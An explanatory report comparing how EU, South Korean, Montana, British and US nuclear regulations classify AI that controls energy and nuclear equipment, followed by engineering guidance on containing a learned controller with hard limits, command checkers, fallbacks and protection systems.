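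McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a substation does more than a minor task. Most energy companies will argue instead that their system isn't a safety component. That argument is also more convenient for them, because a system outside Annex III needs no registration and no written assessment under Article 6. The public register will therefore contain very few of the borderline cases.

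### Duties and dates

Most obligations for a high-risk system fall on its provider. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, run a quality management system, and design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14). For point 2 systems, the provider assesses conformity itself, without needing an outside body, and registers the systems with national authorities instead of in the public part of the EU database.

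The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. The deployer also has duties relating to logs and incidents. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

Eurelectric, the European electricity industry association, asked the Commission whether a company that uses its own high-risk system internally becomes both provider and deployer. The Act's definitions suggest that it does, because a provider can be a company that puts a system into service for its own use. Eurelectric also worried that such a company would have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, but Article 27 exempts grid systems, which fall under point 2 of Annex III, from that assessment.

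A utility can also become a provider by accident. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes an AI system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. An engineer could do this by changing a few lines of configuration so that a supplier's monitoring tool triggers shutdowns automatically.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. As of December 2026, therefore, no grid operator in the EU has to meet the high-risk requirements yet.

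McCann FitzGerald notes that systems already in use before 2 December 2027 stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus clarified that this grace period also covers later units of the same type if one unit was put into service in time and the design stays the same. Suppliers therefore have a reason to install a first unit before December 2027 and avoid changing the design afterwards, even where a change would make the system safer. It is unclear whether nightly retraining counts as a design change.

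The Act doesn't assign liability for damage caused by an AI system. The Florence School of Regulation explains that the EU withdrew its proposal on AI liability and extended its product liability rules to software instead. Those rules don't cover damage to the electricity network itself, so a network company would have to sue its supplier under national law.

### Three systems under the EU test

The simplest case is a load forecaster that predicts tomorrow's demand for the people who schedule generation. The Commission's examples put demand forecasting outside the class because other equipment handles the core safety functions. Another example is a model that forecasts grid imbalances in 15-minute intervals under human supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead market players, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it still excludes the model because there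 is no direct link between the system and the harm.

That reasoning is weaker if the forecast flows automatically into dispatch software, because nobody checks it for errors before it affects the generators. Under CIP-002, such a forecast could meet the 15-minute test. Under the EU draft, it probably stays outside the class, since its purpose is still to forecast and separate equipment protects the network.

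A switching adviser uses alarms and measurements to recommend which breakers to open or close. The Commission's examples could place it inside or outside the high-risk class. One high-risk example is a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution, stability or shutdown. But the Commission also lists two similar systems as outside the class: one that warns the control centre of an impending outage so that the operator can switch loads, and anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks.

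The Commission says it leaves out the outage warning because the warning is one precaution among several and only gives the operator more options. It also says that a false warning creates no outage, which isn't quite right because an operator who acts on one can cause an outage.

Requiring human approval doesn't necessarily keep a system out of the high-risk class either. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that, under the draft, a system can be high-risk even when people are involved, because classification depends on its intended purpose. An advisory system that suggests cheaper switching plans is probably outside the class, but one whose stated purpose is to stop equipment from overloading has a good chance of being inside it, particularly if the control room has no other tool for the job. Until the Commission clarifies its examples, a provider would be wise to write down its reasoning even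 where the Act doesn't require it.

The hardest of the three is a closed-loop voltage controller that adjusts transformers and solar inverters on a local network every minute to reduce losses. European networks normally keep household supply within 10% of 230 volts, so no higher than 253 volts. If a faulty sensor reads low, the controller could raise the voltage to 270 and overheat appliances in several streets.

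The provider can argue that the controller only optimises and automates, which the Omnibus recitals exclude from safety functions. It can add that the network needs voltage control to work, so the controller isn't an extra safeguard of the kind Recital 55 describes. But the second part of the definition requires only that a malfunction endanger people or property, and overheating appliances can start fires. The definition is in the Act's operative text, which recitals can help interpret but can't overrule.

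The better reading is that a closed-loop controller is a safety component if its errors can reach customers, and probably isn't one if independent equipment reliably blocks dangerous settings. But the Commission's examples for electricity include no such controller, so providers have little guidance. Strangely, a tool that only flags anomalies could end up classed as high-risk while software that moves equipment by itself is not.

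The industry and its critics disagree about how wide the class should be. Eurelectric wants it limited to systems that directly affect safety components, arguing that a broad reading would add compliance work without improving safety. The Florence School of Regulation reports that stakeholders and researchers often call the definition too narrow because it may leave out uses such as managing customers' demand. That criticism is stronger for systems that control thousands of devices to save money, since the same error across those devices could disturb a whole region.

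### South Korea's high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, so its duties on energy AI took effect almost two years before the EU's. Under Article 2, an AI system is "high-impact" if it is used in a listed area and is capable of significantly affecting, or endangering, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The list begins with energy supply and has a separate entry for the safe management and operation of nuclear facilities.

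The Korean definition can cover AI that isn't a safety component. If a fault in the voltage controller could seriously endanger people, the controller qualifies whether its maker sold it for safety or for efficiency. The load forecaster is used in a covered area but would probably fail the second condition, because a bad forecast for tomorrow rarely threatens anyone's life. The switching adviser could qualify, since the definition makes no exception for systems that only advise.

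Businesses must check in advance whether their AI is high-impact, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm. A company that offers high-impact AI must tell users about it in advance. It also needs a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results as far as technically possible, measures to protect users, human supervision, and documents showing it has done all this.

These duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A grid company that buys a controller and runs it on its own network looks more like a user, which would leave the duties with the supplier. The EU gives deployers their own duties, which seems better for grid equipment because the supplier doesn't decide which breakers the software can reach.

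The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size would matter little to a large utility, but an order to correct or suspend a system could be expensive.

### Montana's rule on AI in control

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is much shorter, and its main purpose is to limit the state's power to restrict the private use of computers and software. Its section on critical infrastructure requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy if a "critical" AI system controls a facility "in whole or in part".

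Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) supplies the list of facilities, which comes from a trespass law and so includes prisons and cable television lines. It also includes power stations, substations, electrical control centres, transmission and distribution lines, refineries, chemical plants, and gas and water facilities. Montana therefore covers the process plants that point 2 of the EU's Annex III mostly leaves out.

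An AI system is critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one, but the Act doesn't define "consequential decision". A command to disconnect a town would surely qualify, but a small voltage change repeated every minute is harder to classify.

The exclusions are broad. Four closely resemble the EU's exemption for minor tasks, including preparatory work and detecting patterns in decisions. Another exempts software that gives information or recommendations in natural language, if an acceptable use policy bans unlawful content. Most commercial chatbots have such a policy. A switching adviser built on a language model could therefore fall outside the Act, even though one that influences operators just as much through a graphical display might be covered.

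The duty is light. The deployer must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's for AI risk management, but it writes the policy after deploying the system, and the Act sets no deadline. The Act also doesn't require the deployer to send the policy to anyone, and it states no penalty for failing to write one. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance. The Act doesn't require such a plan to cover AI, so a utility might try to rely on a cyber security plan that never mentions its controller.

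MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the original bill would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*, and the Act took effect on approval. It is now codified as Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

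The deleted requirement for a shutdown capability would have done more for safety than the remaining requirement for a policy. An inspector can test a shutdown capability, and the operators at Yokkaichi needed to know that they could use theirs. A policy written after the software is running may only describe what the utility has chosen to do anyway.

### Guidance in Great Britain and an audit in New York

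Great Britain has no legal class for energy AI. Ofgem describes its AI guidance as good practice that it encourages the sector to adopt. The second version, from 13 May 2026, applies to everyone involved with AI in the sector, including technology companies and consumer groups. It creates no new duties, because Ofgem considers the existing regulatory framework adequate for now. Licensed companies must already comply with their licence conditions and with general law, such as health and safety law.

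Ofgem prefers to regulate outcomes because detailed rules would have to anticipate every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes quickly. It expects companies to take stronger precautions where harm to customers, the market or the energy system is more likely or would be more serious. A company could therefore justify light precautions with an optimistic guess about the likelihood of harm. Ofgem partly guards against this by asking for an assessment based on evidence.

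Ofgem also treats the AI as one component of a larger system that includes equipment and people. Because the AI's reliability is hard to determine, much of the system's overall reliability is likely to come from the other components. For the load forecaster, Ofgem suggests combining AI with traditional models or using AI only in conditions that suit it. For AI that controls physical equipment, such as battery storage, it warns of damage to devices and of inappropriate shutdowns that could cascade. Its suggested precautions include guardrails that keep the system in a safe state and training that helps operators recognise a malfunction and intervene.

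This handles the voltage controller more sensibly than the EU's definition does, because the company is expected to consider what a fault would do, whatever the controller's official purpose. The weakness is that a company breaks no rule merely by ignoring the guidance, so Ofgem would have to show that it had breached a licence condition or some other duty.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI. The regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure as utilities rely on AI more, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). Like Arizona's inquiry of March 2026, the audit doesn't put any system in a legal class. It could still help regulators define one, because they can't easily decide which systems to include without knowing which utilities have closed-loop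 control.

### How the triggers compare

| Regime | What brings a system in | Main basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III point 2 | It is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Function, with impact as a second way in | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | It is used in a listed area and could significantly affect life, safety or rights | Sector and impact | In force since 22 January 2026 |
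| Montana's Right to Compute Act | It controls a listed facility at least partly, and makes or strongly shapes consequential decisions | Control, the nearest to autonomy | In force since 16 April 2025 |
| Ofgem's guidance | Any use of AI in the energy sector | Impact and likelihood | Voluntary; second version May 2026 |

None of the four uses a scale of autonomy. The EU's definition of AI covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so a system's level doesn't determine whether it is high-risk. Autonomy still has some influence in practice, because the Commission repeatedly excludes systems in its examples on the ground that an operator makes the decision. Montana comes closest by requiring that the AI control the facility, but control "in part" is enough, and that could mean anything from one valve to a whole substation.

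The next table applies the three statutes to four systems. The fourth is a learned controller on a distillation column like the one at Yokkaichi. The answers are based on the most likely reading of each statute, but courts could decide otherwise.

| System | EU | South Korea | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster used by planners | Not high-risk | Probably not high-impact | Not covered, because it controls nothing |
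| Switching adviser | Unclear; depends on its stated purpose | Possibly high-impact | Unclear; probably excluded if it is a chatbot |
| Closed-loop voltage controller | Arguably high-risk if its faults can endanger people or property | Probably high-impact | Probably covered |
| Controller on a chemical plant's column | Outside Annex III; possibly high-risk as part of a regulated product | Probably outside the listed areas | Probably covered |

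Whether a law covers the chemical plant depends on which sectors the law lists. The plant's controller moves valves without approval, and a serious failure could kill workers, but making an ingredient of synthetic rubber isn't energy supply. Montana's law covers the plant because its list, which was written to keep trespassers out, includes chemical and rubber factories.

Even within one EU country, the same voltage controller might be high-risk at a company that the government has designated as a critical entity but not at another company. Its consequence grade could be the same at both, since an overvoltage would damage the same kinds of appliances.

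A utility therefore can't determine a system's risk tier from its legal class. If the law singles out a system, the legal duties set a minimum, and the tier may require more. If the law doesn't, the reason may be the software's stated purpose, the owner's legal status or the installation date, none of which makes a bad command less harmful. Each register entry should record the legal class and the reason for it separately from the tier, because a new purpose or a new version of the guidelines could change the class without affecting the tier.

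## How nuclear regulators grade AI

None of the AI laws that cover energy uses a scale of autonomy, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has defined levels of autonomy. In 2024 it joined Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) in a paper that considers autonomy together with the consequences of failure. Neither the NRC's levels nor the joint paper is binding. AI has to fit into older, binding rules that grade a plant's equipment by its importance to safety and limit what the owner may change without permission.

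### Safety classes that predate AI

At a US plant, equipment is "safety-related" if the plant relies on it in an accident to keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact, shut the reactor down or limit the release of radiation. An optional NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.69, also considers how much each item contributes to the plant's overall risk. ("10 CFR" is the part of the US federal code that contains the NRC's rules.) This gives four risk-informed safety classes, or RISCs:

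| | Significant for safety | Of low significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1 | RISC-3 |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2 | RISC-4 |

An emergency cooling pump would typically be RISC-1 and an office ventilation fan RISC-4. IEC 61226, an international standard for nuclear control systems, similarly sorts functions into categories, and the most important category has its own software standard, IEC 60880.

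Regulators can grade AI software largely by the equipment it serves. Slides from the NRC (2026) apply this idea to condition monitoring, which uses sensors and software to track equipment health. Reviewers would consider the equipment's RISC class; whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts; what its failure would lead to; and how proven the technology is. A model that predicts bearing wear on the emergency pump would therefore get more scrutiny than the same model on the fan. Autonomy isn't one of the four factors, which is reasonable as long as people decide when to repair the pump.

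### The NRC's autonomy levels

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023 as NUREG-2261, sets out levels from 0 to 4.

| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Insight | Assists with optimisation, guidance or office work that would not affect plant safety, security or control |
| 2 | Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control; a person vets them and carries them out |
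| 3 | Operation | Makes such decisions and acts on them while a person supervises |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | Operates, controls and adapts without relying on a person |

The NRC calls the levels "notional" and expects that higher levels may need more regulatory scrutiny. The levels leave some gaps. For example, software that sends a command once an operator approves it falls somewhere between levels 2 and 3, though it has its own level on the older ten-level scale.

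The levels also mix autonomy with consequence. A person makes the decision in both levels 1 and 2, and the main difference is whether a mistake could affect the plant. A controller that runs an office building's heating by itself is highly autonomous but doesn't affect the reactor, so it doesn't fit any level well.

The plan usefully distinguishes autonomy from automation. A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down without human approval, but engineers set in advance both the limit that triggers it and the action it takes. In an autonomous system, both come from training on data. The protection system is therefore not at level 4.

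### Four regions of consequence and autonomy

CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) treats consequence and autonomy as separate axes and divides each in half, which makes four regions.

| Region | If the AI fails | Who acts | What the regulators look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no effect on safety or security | People, with the AI's help | More flexibility, but attention to indirect effects |
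| 2 | Little or no effect | The AI, supervised or alone | Upkeep of the model, and a change-control process set in advance |
| 3 | Possibly a significant effect | People, with the AI's help | Robust verification of any output before people act on it |
| 4 | Possibly a significant effect | The AI, supervised or alone | An AI that works properly, or sturdier equipment that limits the harm when it doesn't |

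Region 3 includes tools that help engineers design or maintain safety systems. People have time to check their output, but an unnoticed error could end up in the safety systems of several reactors. Region 4 includes AI-optimised control and protection, where a person might technically be able to check each output, but not within a reasonable time.

For region 3, the three regulators want human checks on the AI's advice to be robust. Under the illustrative tiers described earlier, a high-consequence advisory system gets only a tier 2 review, on the assumption that people check its advice. A nuclear plant using such tiers would need to test that assumption before accepting the lower tier.

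A system can also appear to belong in region 1 and still affect safety. In the paper's example, an AI tool analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor and put a demand on its safety systems. The tool has no connection to the reactor, so a reviewer who looked only at its permissions would miss the problem.

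CNSC, ONR and NRC also say that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. They conclude that confidence may have to come from the rest of the system, such as conventional equipment that limits the AI's outputs to a safe range. They advise using the simplest technology that does the job, which may mean not using AI. For an AI adviser in a control room, they would expect the owner to find the existing standards that apply, identify what those standards miss, and deal with the remaining risk.

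In some applications, the consequences of failure may be so severe that the owner would find it very hard to justify using AI. In others, the benefits may clearly outweigh the risk, as when a robot takes over work that exposes people to radiation. The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and one regulator's acceptance of a system doesn't commit the other two.

### The change test in 10 CFR 50.59

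A US plant's licence relies on its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner may change the plant without asking the NRC first if two conditions hold. The change must not require new technical specifications, which are the operating limits attached to the licence, and it must not meet any of eight criteria. The owner needs a licence amendment if the change would:

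- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, or the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety, that the report already evaluates
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from those evaluated
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel
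- depart from an analysis method that the report uses to show that the plant is safe

(The first three items contain two criteria each.) The owner does the evaluation, keeps a record of it, and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. The test applies only to changes that affect what equipment is designed to do, how the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that it works. It would not normally cover a model that helps planners order spare parts.

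Suppose a plant wants to replace its feedwater controller with one trained by machine learning. Feedwater carries heat away from the reactor, and the safety report covers accidents involving too much or too little of it. The owner first has to show that the new controller would increase the frequency of those accidents no more than minimally. For conventional digital equipment, engineers can argue from the design, the quality of the development work and years of operation elsewhere. A learned controller weakens all three arguments, because nobody can trace its behaviour to a written design and a retrained version no longer has quite the same operating history.

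The criterion about different results may be easier to satisfy. If the report already analyses all the valves opening as far as they can, it may cover the worst the controller can do, however strangely the controller behaves. But if the owner lets the same software control the turbine valves too, one error could cause two disturbances at once that the report analyses only separately.

Nightly retraining, already a problem for a utility's own approvals, makes the test even harder to apply. The rule depends on comparing the plant before and after each change, so the owner would need 365 evaluations a year, or one that somehow covered everything the controller might learn.

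AI can also fail the test without acting on equipment. One of the talks listed in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* covered an international benchmark of machine-learning models that predict critical heat flux, the point at which fuel can no longer shed heat properly and may overheat. An owner that replaced the method in its safety report with such a model would generally need the NRC to approve the new method first.

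At the same 2025 workshop, the software company Nuclearn gave a talk on using AI for 50.59 paperwork. Errors in this seemingly administrative work could affect the plant itself. If a language model wrongly concludes that a change needs no approval and the engineer signs the paperwork, the plant could install equipment that the NRC should have reviewed.

A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, so plant operators should check the current wording before relying on these criteria.

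### What the British sandboxes found

British regulators mostly set goals for nuclear plants and let each owner show how it meets them. This leaves room for AI but gives owners little idea of what evidence will be enough. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency have therefore run two regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. These test the safety argument rather than the software, unlike the technical sandbox Ofgem has proposed.

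The first, in 2023, looked at AI that uses plant data to judge the condition of structures, and a robot arm in a glovebox, a sealed box for handling radioactive material. Its findings are in ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. Where a failure could have significant consequences, the participants advised assuming that the AI will fail, by setting its probability of failure to 1, so the rest of the system has to keep people safe.

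This led to a mechanical solution for the glovebox. The most important change was to replace it with a containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault, so that a bad command might ruin the work but would not break the barrier. This is a more convincing safeguard than a better-trained robot, and an engineer can test it without understanding the AI.

The participants also recommended locking the algorithm and introducing AI in phases. They thought continuously learning systems might be acceptable as aids with no safety role, but were unlikely to be justifiable in safety-related operation. Self-learning could also be difficult to reconcile with the guidance on Licence Condition 22, the British rule on modifying existing plant, so retraining raises much the same problem in Britain as it does under 50.59 in the United States.

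The second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026, and ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports the results. The aim was to move gradually from uses with low autonomy and low consequences towards the middle of the three-regulator diagram. Both subjects, weld inspection and waste handling, used models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed.

In the weld case, AI would examine X-ray images and sort them into cleared and defective. A qualified radiographer would review every image showing defects that need action, but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target, which ONR describes as the current industry standard, is to detect 90% of defects that need action, with 95% statistical confidence.

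The sampling matters because the dangerous mistakes are among the cleared films. If a batch has 100 welds with serious defects and the AI finds 90, the other ten are cleared. A radiographer who checks one cleared film in 20 would find, on average, only about one missed defect in every two such batches. Human inspectors miss defects too, but different people are less likely than copies of one model to keep missing the same kind. Training data is also scarce, because good manufacturing produces few defects.

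One of the waste projects would separate intermediate-level waste from less radioactive items. The current manual process makes no errors in where it sends waste, while the AI's detection performance is about 80%. A conventional gamma detector would check only the items the AI picks out, so it could not catch any that the AI overlooked. Whether a missed item matters depends on where unrecognised items go by default. Sending them all to the more secure store would be safe but would reduce the savings from the technology, which Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority projects at more than £400 million.

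ONR found no fundamental reason why either approach would be incompatible with existing regulation, but the regulators had limited information, and their findings are not a formal position. In some cases, the AI also played only a small part, and other steps partly compensated for its mistakes. The result is therefore weak evidence about an AI system that a reactor depends on.

The second sandbox produced a practical way to handle frequent updates. Owners should define in advance how to judge whether a change affects the model's inputs, its behaviour or later safety functions, and revalidate only as much as necessary. Moving a model to a new application would always require a fresh assessment, even if the task looked the same.

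### Publications in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has mostly worked on guidance. According to the NRC, a 2024 assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides found them generally sufficient for AI. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the assessment identified 71 guides with possible gaps. Some guides imply that a person will carry out a task, and others describe test programmes that might not cover AI.

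An NRC working group considered nine possible responses and judged new rulemaking, relying on industry standards, and changing nothing to be among the least desirable. It preferred to start with particular topics, such as online monitoring, and choose a suitable kind of guidance for each. This should be quicker than writing a rule, but Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and reviewers can't easily tell whether an application is complete.

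The NRC worked with two US national laboratories on a mock application for a machine-learning safety system to find out what a review would involve. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the mock application. The team presented a draft report in March 2026. The NRC's graded approach to condition monitoring came out in February 2026. No regulatory guide devoted to AI appears to have followed by December.

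The NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* (September 2025) covers the agency's own use of AI and doesn't replace the autonomy levels in NUREG-2261. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies.

In Britain, ONR published new research alongside its second sandbox. The Canadian regulator does not appear to have issued AI guidance of its own since the joint paper. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published an introduction to deploying AI in the nuclear power industry (NR-T-1.26). In April 2026 it was still preparing a technical document on safety and security, and ONR chairs that work.

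### What operating plants use

According to ONR, there were few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations in April 2026, and particularly few that supported safety-related functions. The NRC's workshop programmes give some idea of what US companies are working on, although a tool described in a talk's title isn't necessarily in daily use at a plant.

Most of the talks by plant owners are about documents and engineering work. In 2021, Exelon spoke about automating its corrective action programme, which handles problems that staff report. In 2025, Duke Energy described AI support for renewing plant licences, and in 2026, Constellation described AI-assisted engineering. None of the plant owners' talk titles refers to AI operating a reactor.

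Some uses are closer to the reactor. Westinghouse, a reactor supplier, presented a machine-learning tool that optimises how fuel is arranged in the core. It fits region 3 because a poor arrangement could affect safety, but engineers have time to analyse the arrangement before loading the fuel. AI is also likely to be used for monitoring. A report prepared for the NRC by Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examines how advanced monitoring, including AI, could help plants meet the testing requirements for safety-related equipment.

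### Safety functions and autonomous reactors

The case for keeping AI out of safety functions rests mainly on the lack of evidence that it is reliable enough. In research for ONR, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that an AI component can't currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, because nobody can fully specify what the component should do and testing can cover only part of what it might do. Better explanations of its decisions would help, but the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in a Nuclear Energy Agency project found them insufficient on their own for higher-consequence uses.

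There is also little to gain from using AI in a reactor protection system, which compares measurements with fixed limits and shuts the reactor down if one is crossed. Conventional equipment already does this well. A learned replacement would have to do this simple task better, despite being much harder to check.

Developers of small reactors have a stronger case, because they want autonomy mostly for normal operation. Suppose a reactor needs 20 licensed operators to cover all shifts, at $150,000 each, or $3 million a year. If the reactor runs 90% of the time, the operators would add about 40 cents per megawatt-hour to the cost of power from a 1,000-megawatt plant and about $76 at a 5-megawatt one, which could make the smaller reactor's power unaffordable. Idaho National Laboratory gave a talk on the autonomous operation of advanced reactors at the NRC's September 2025 workshop.

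Developers can also argue that a small reactor that cools itself without pumps would do less harm if its controller failed. This would lower the consequence grade without requiring anyone to trust the AI, because the argument depends on the reactor's physical design, which regulators know how to assess. Conventional automation, without AI, may also be enough to operate a reactor autonomously if it runs at steady power for months.

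The two sides partly agree. A learned controller could run the reactor within fixed limits, with separate conventional equipment to shut it down if anything goes wrong. ONR sees signs that this design could make some systems safe enough. Adelard accepts that AI may be justified where its benefits outweigh its risks, provided the remaining risk is tolerable.

But the quality of the controller still matters when there is a protection system. A controller that causes ten shutdowns a year instead of one triggers the protection system ten times as often, giving it ten times as many chances to fail. This is the problem in the regulators' turbine example, and why the first 50.59 criterion concerns the frequency of accidents.

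An unstaffed site also has nobody nearby to take over. The participants in the first British sandbox wanted an AI system to enter a safe state automatically and then give the operator time to decide what to do. That suits a reactor that stays cool by itself after shutdown, but a large plant that needs pumps to remove the remaining heat can't wait. Shutdown keeps the small reactor safe, but it causes a blackout if the reactor is a remote town's only power supply, and the consequence grade has to include that too.

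## Safety evidence before an AI system may act on equipment

Containment also makes sense on grids and in process plants. The operator assumes that the AI will eventually send a bad command and designs the rest of the system so that the command does little harm. The learned controller operates within fixed limits, and separate conventional equipment can shut the plant down.

Before approving closed-loop control, reviewers need evidence of how often the AI makes dangerous mistakes and how well those mistakes are contained. Evidence of containment is much easier to get, mainly because nobody can test an AI system long enough to show that dangerous mistakes are very rare.

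### Limits, checker, fallback and shutdown

Hard limits set the lowest and highest values the AI may request and how fast it may change the requested value. For a power station, they might allow any output from 100 to 300 megawatts (MW) and no change faster than 10 MW a minute. The limits belong in the local controller or another device that the AI has no permission to alter, because a bad update to the AI could erase limits stored in its own software.

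A checker like the one in the battery dispatcher tests each command against the current state of the equipment. If the checker rejects too many commands, or the AI stops sending them, the fallback takes over.

The last layer is the safety instrumented system or, on the grid, the protection relays. The AI must have no account or network path that could change their settings. Many plants also use a key switch that someone has to turn by hand before anyone can edit the safety logic.

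Engineers enclosed complex controllers in simpler devices long before controllers used machine learning. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an International Society of Automation briefing that draws on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, describes digital upgrades at nuclear plants in the 1990s. The upgrade software was too large for formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. For some systems whose failure would have extreme consequences, engineers enclosed the complex device in a small logic-based one that they could test fully.

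### One rejected command

Suppose a learned controller sets the output of a gas-fired power station every five minutes. The station is producing 180 MW. A nearby line is carrying 380 MW of its 400 MW limit, and according to the checker's model of the grid, 60% of any extra output will flow over that line.

1. The controller requests 220 MW, an increase of 40 MW.
2. The request passes the hard limits. It is between 100 and 300 MW, and the station may move by up to 50 MW in five minutes.
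3. The checker predicts the load on the line: 380 + 0.6 × 40 = 404 MW. This is over the limit, so it rejects the command.
4. The station stays at 180 MW, the last setting that passed.
5. The checker notifies the controller of the rejection. Otherwise the controller would plan its next move as if the station were on its way to 220 MW.
6. The checker records the command, the readings and the reason, and alerts the control room. After three rejections in a row, the station goes back to the schedule that the operator entered.

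The checker could instead have trimmed the increase to 33 MW, which would bring the line almost exactly to its limit. Trimming works well for a single set point. When the AI chooses several settings together, like the 12 in the chilled-water trials, rejecting the whole set is safer because changing one setting can produce a combination that nobody has evaluated.

Holding the last setting isn't always safe, and neither is stopping the equipment. A battery can usually stop charging safely, but stopping the pump that feeds a boiler creates a new danger. The owner therefore has to work out a safe response for each piece of equipment. They also have to make sure the fallback starts from the current settings, so that switching to it doesn't cause a sudden change.

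### What a checker misses

Commands that are safe individually can be unsafe in sequence. Suppose the controller requests 30 MW more from the station, and the checker predicts 398 MW on the line and approves the command. If the station responds slowly, the line may still be carrying only 381 MW when the controller requests another 30 MW. The checker then predicts 399 MW and approves that command too. Once both increases take effect, the line carries 416 MW. The checker can prevent this by counting approved increases that haven't taken effect yet. Other sequences are harder to anticipate. For example, a controller could wear out a valve by moving it back and forth all night within its limits.

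Momentum causes a similar problem in process plants. Suppose a reaction vessel has a limit of 180°C. It is at 170°C and rising by 3°C a minute, and cooling takes five minutes to have any effect. A checker that looks only at the current temperature finds 10 degrees to spare, but the vessel is already going to reach 185°C. A better test is:

current value + rate of rise × delay before cooling works ≤ limit

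At this rate of rise, the fallback has to take over by 165°C. More generally, the switch must come while the plant can still reach a safe state, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety systems. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report also describes control barrier functions, which apply the same idea to more complicated equipment by calculating the region that the plant can be guaranteed not to leave. These functions tend to be conservative, so they may take control from the AI earlier than necessary.

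As with the battery dispatcher, a faulty sensor gives the checker and the AI the same wrong reading if both rely on it. The owner can add a separate sensor and also compare readings from different sensors. The power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses, so one stuck reading will usually show up as a mismatch.

The grid model can also be wrong. The 60% figure might hold only while a parallel line is in service. If a maintenance crew has disconnected that line and the model still shows it in service, all the extra output flows over the remaining line. For a 30 MW increase, the checker predicts a flow of 398 MW on that line, but the actual flow is 410 MW. A careful owner would update the model automatically from the switch positions, or set the limits for the worst likely arrangement of the grid.

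A checker that only examines commands will also miss a failure to act. If the line is overloading and the AI sends nothing, the checker has nothing to reject. A timer can start the fallback if the AI stops transmitting, but not if it keeps sending "no change". The checker therefore has to monitor the line as well as the commands.

Tighter limits reduce all these risks, but they also make the AI less useful. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter. For example, a controller that may move only 2 MW from the conventional schedule would offer the owner little benefit over the schedule itself.

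The checker can use machine learning too, for instance to recognise inputs unlike the training data. The owner then has to show that the checker is sufficiently independent of the AI it checks. Two networks trained on the same records will probably have the same gaps, so TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, hardware and sensors.

### What a SIL requires

Safety integrity levels (SILs) set the standard for the last layer. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels, and SIL 4 is the strictest. It distinguishes low-demand safety functions, which the plant needs at most once a year, from those it needs more often or continuously. The low-demand limits shown here come from Pepperl+Fuchs, an industrial sensor maker.

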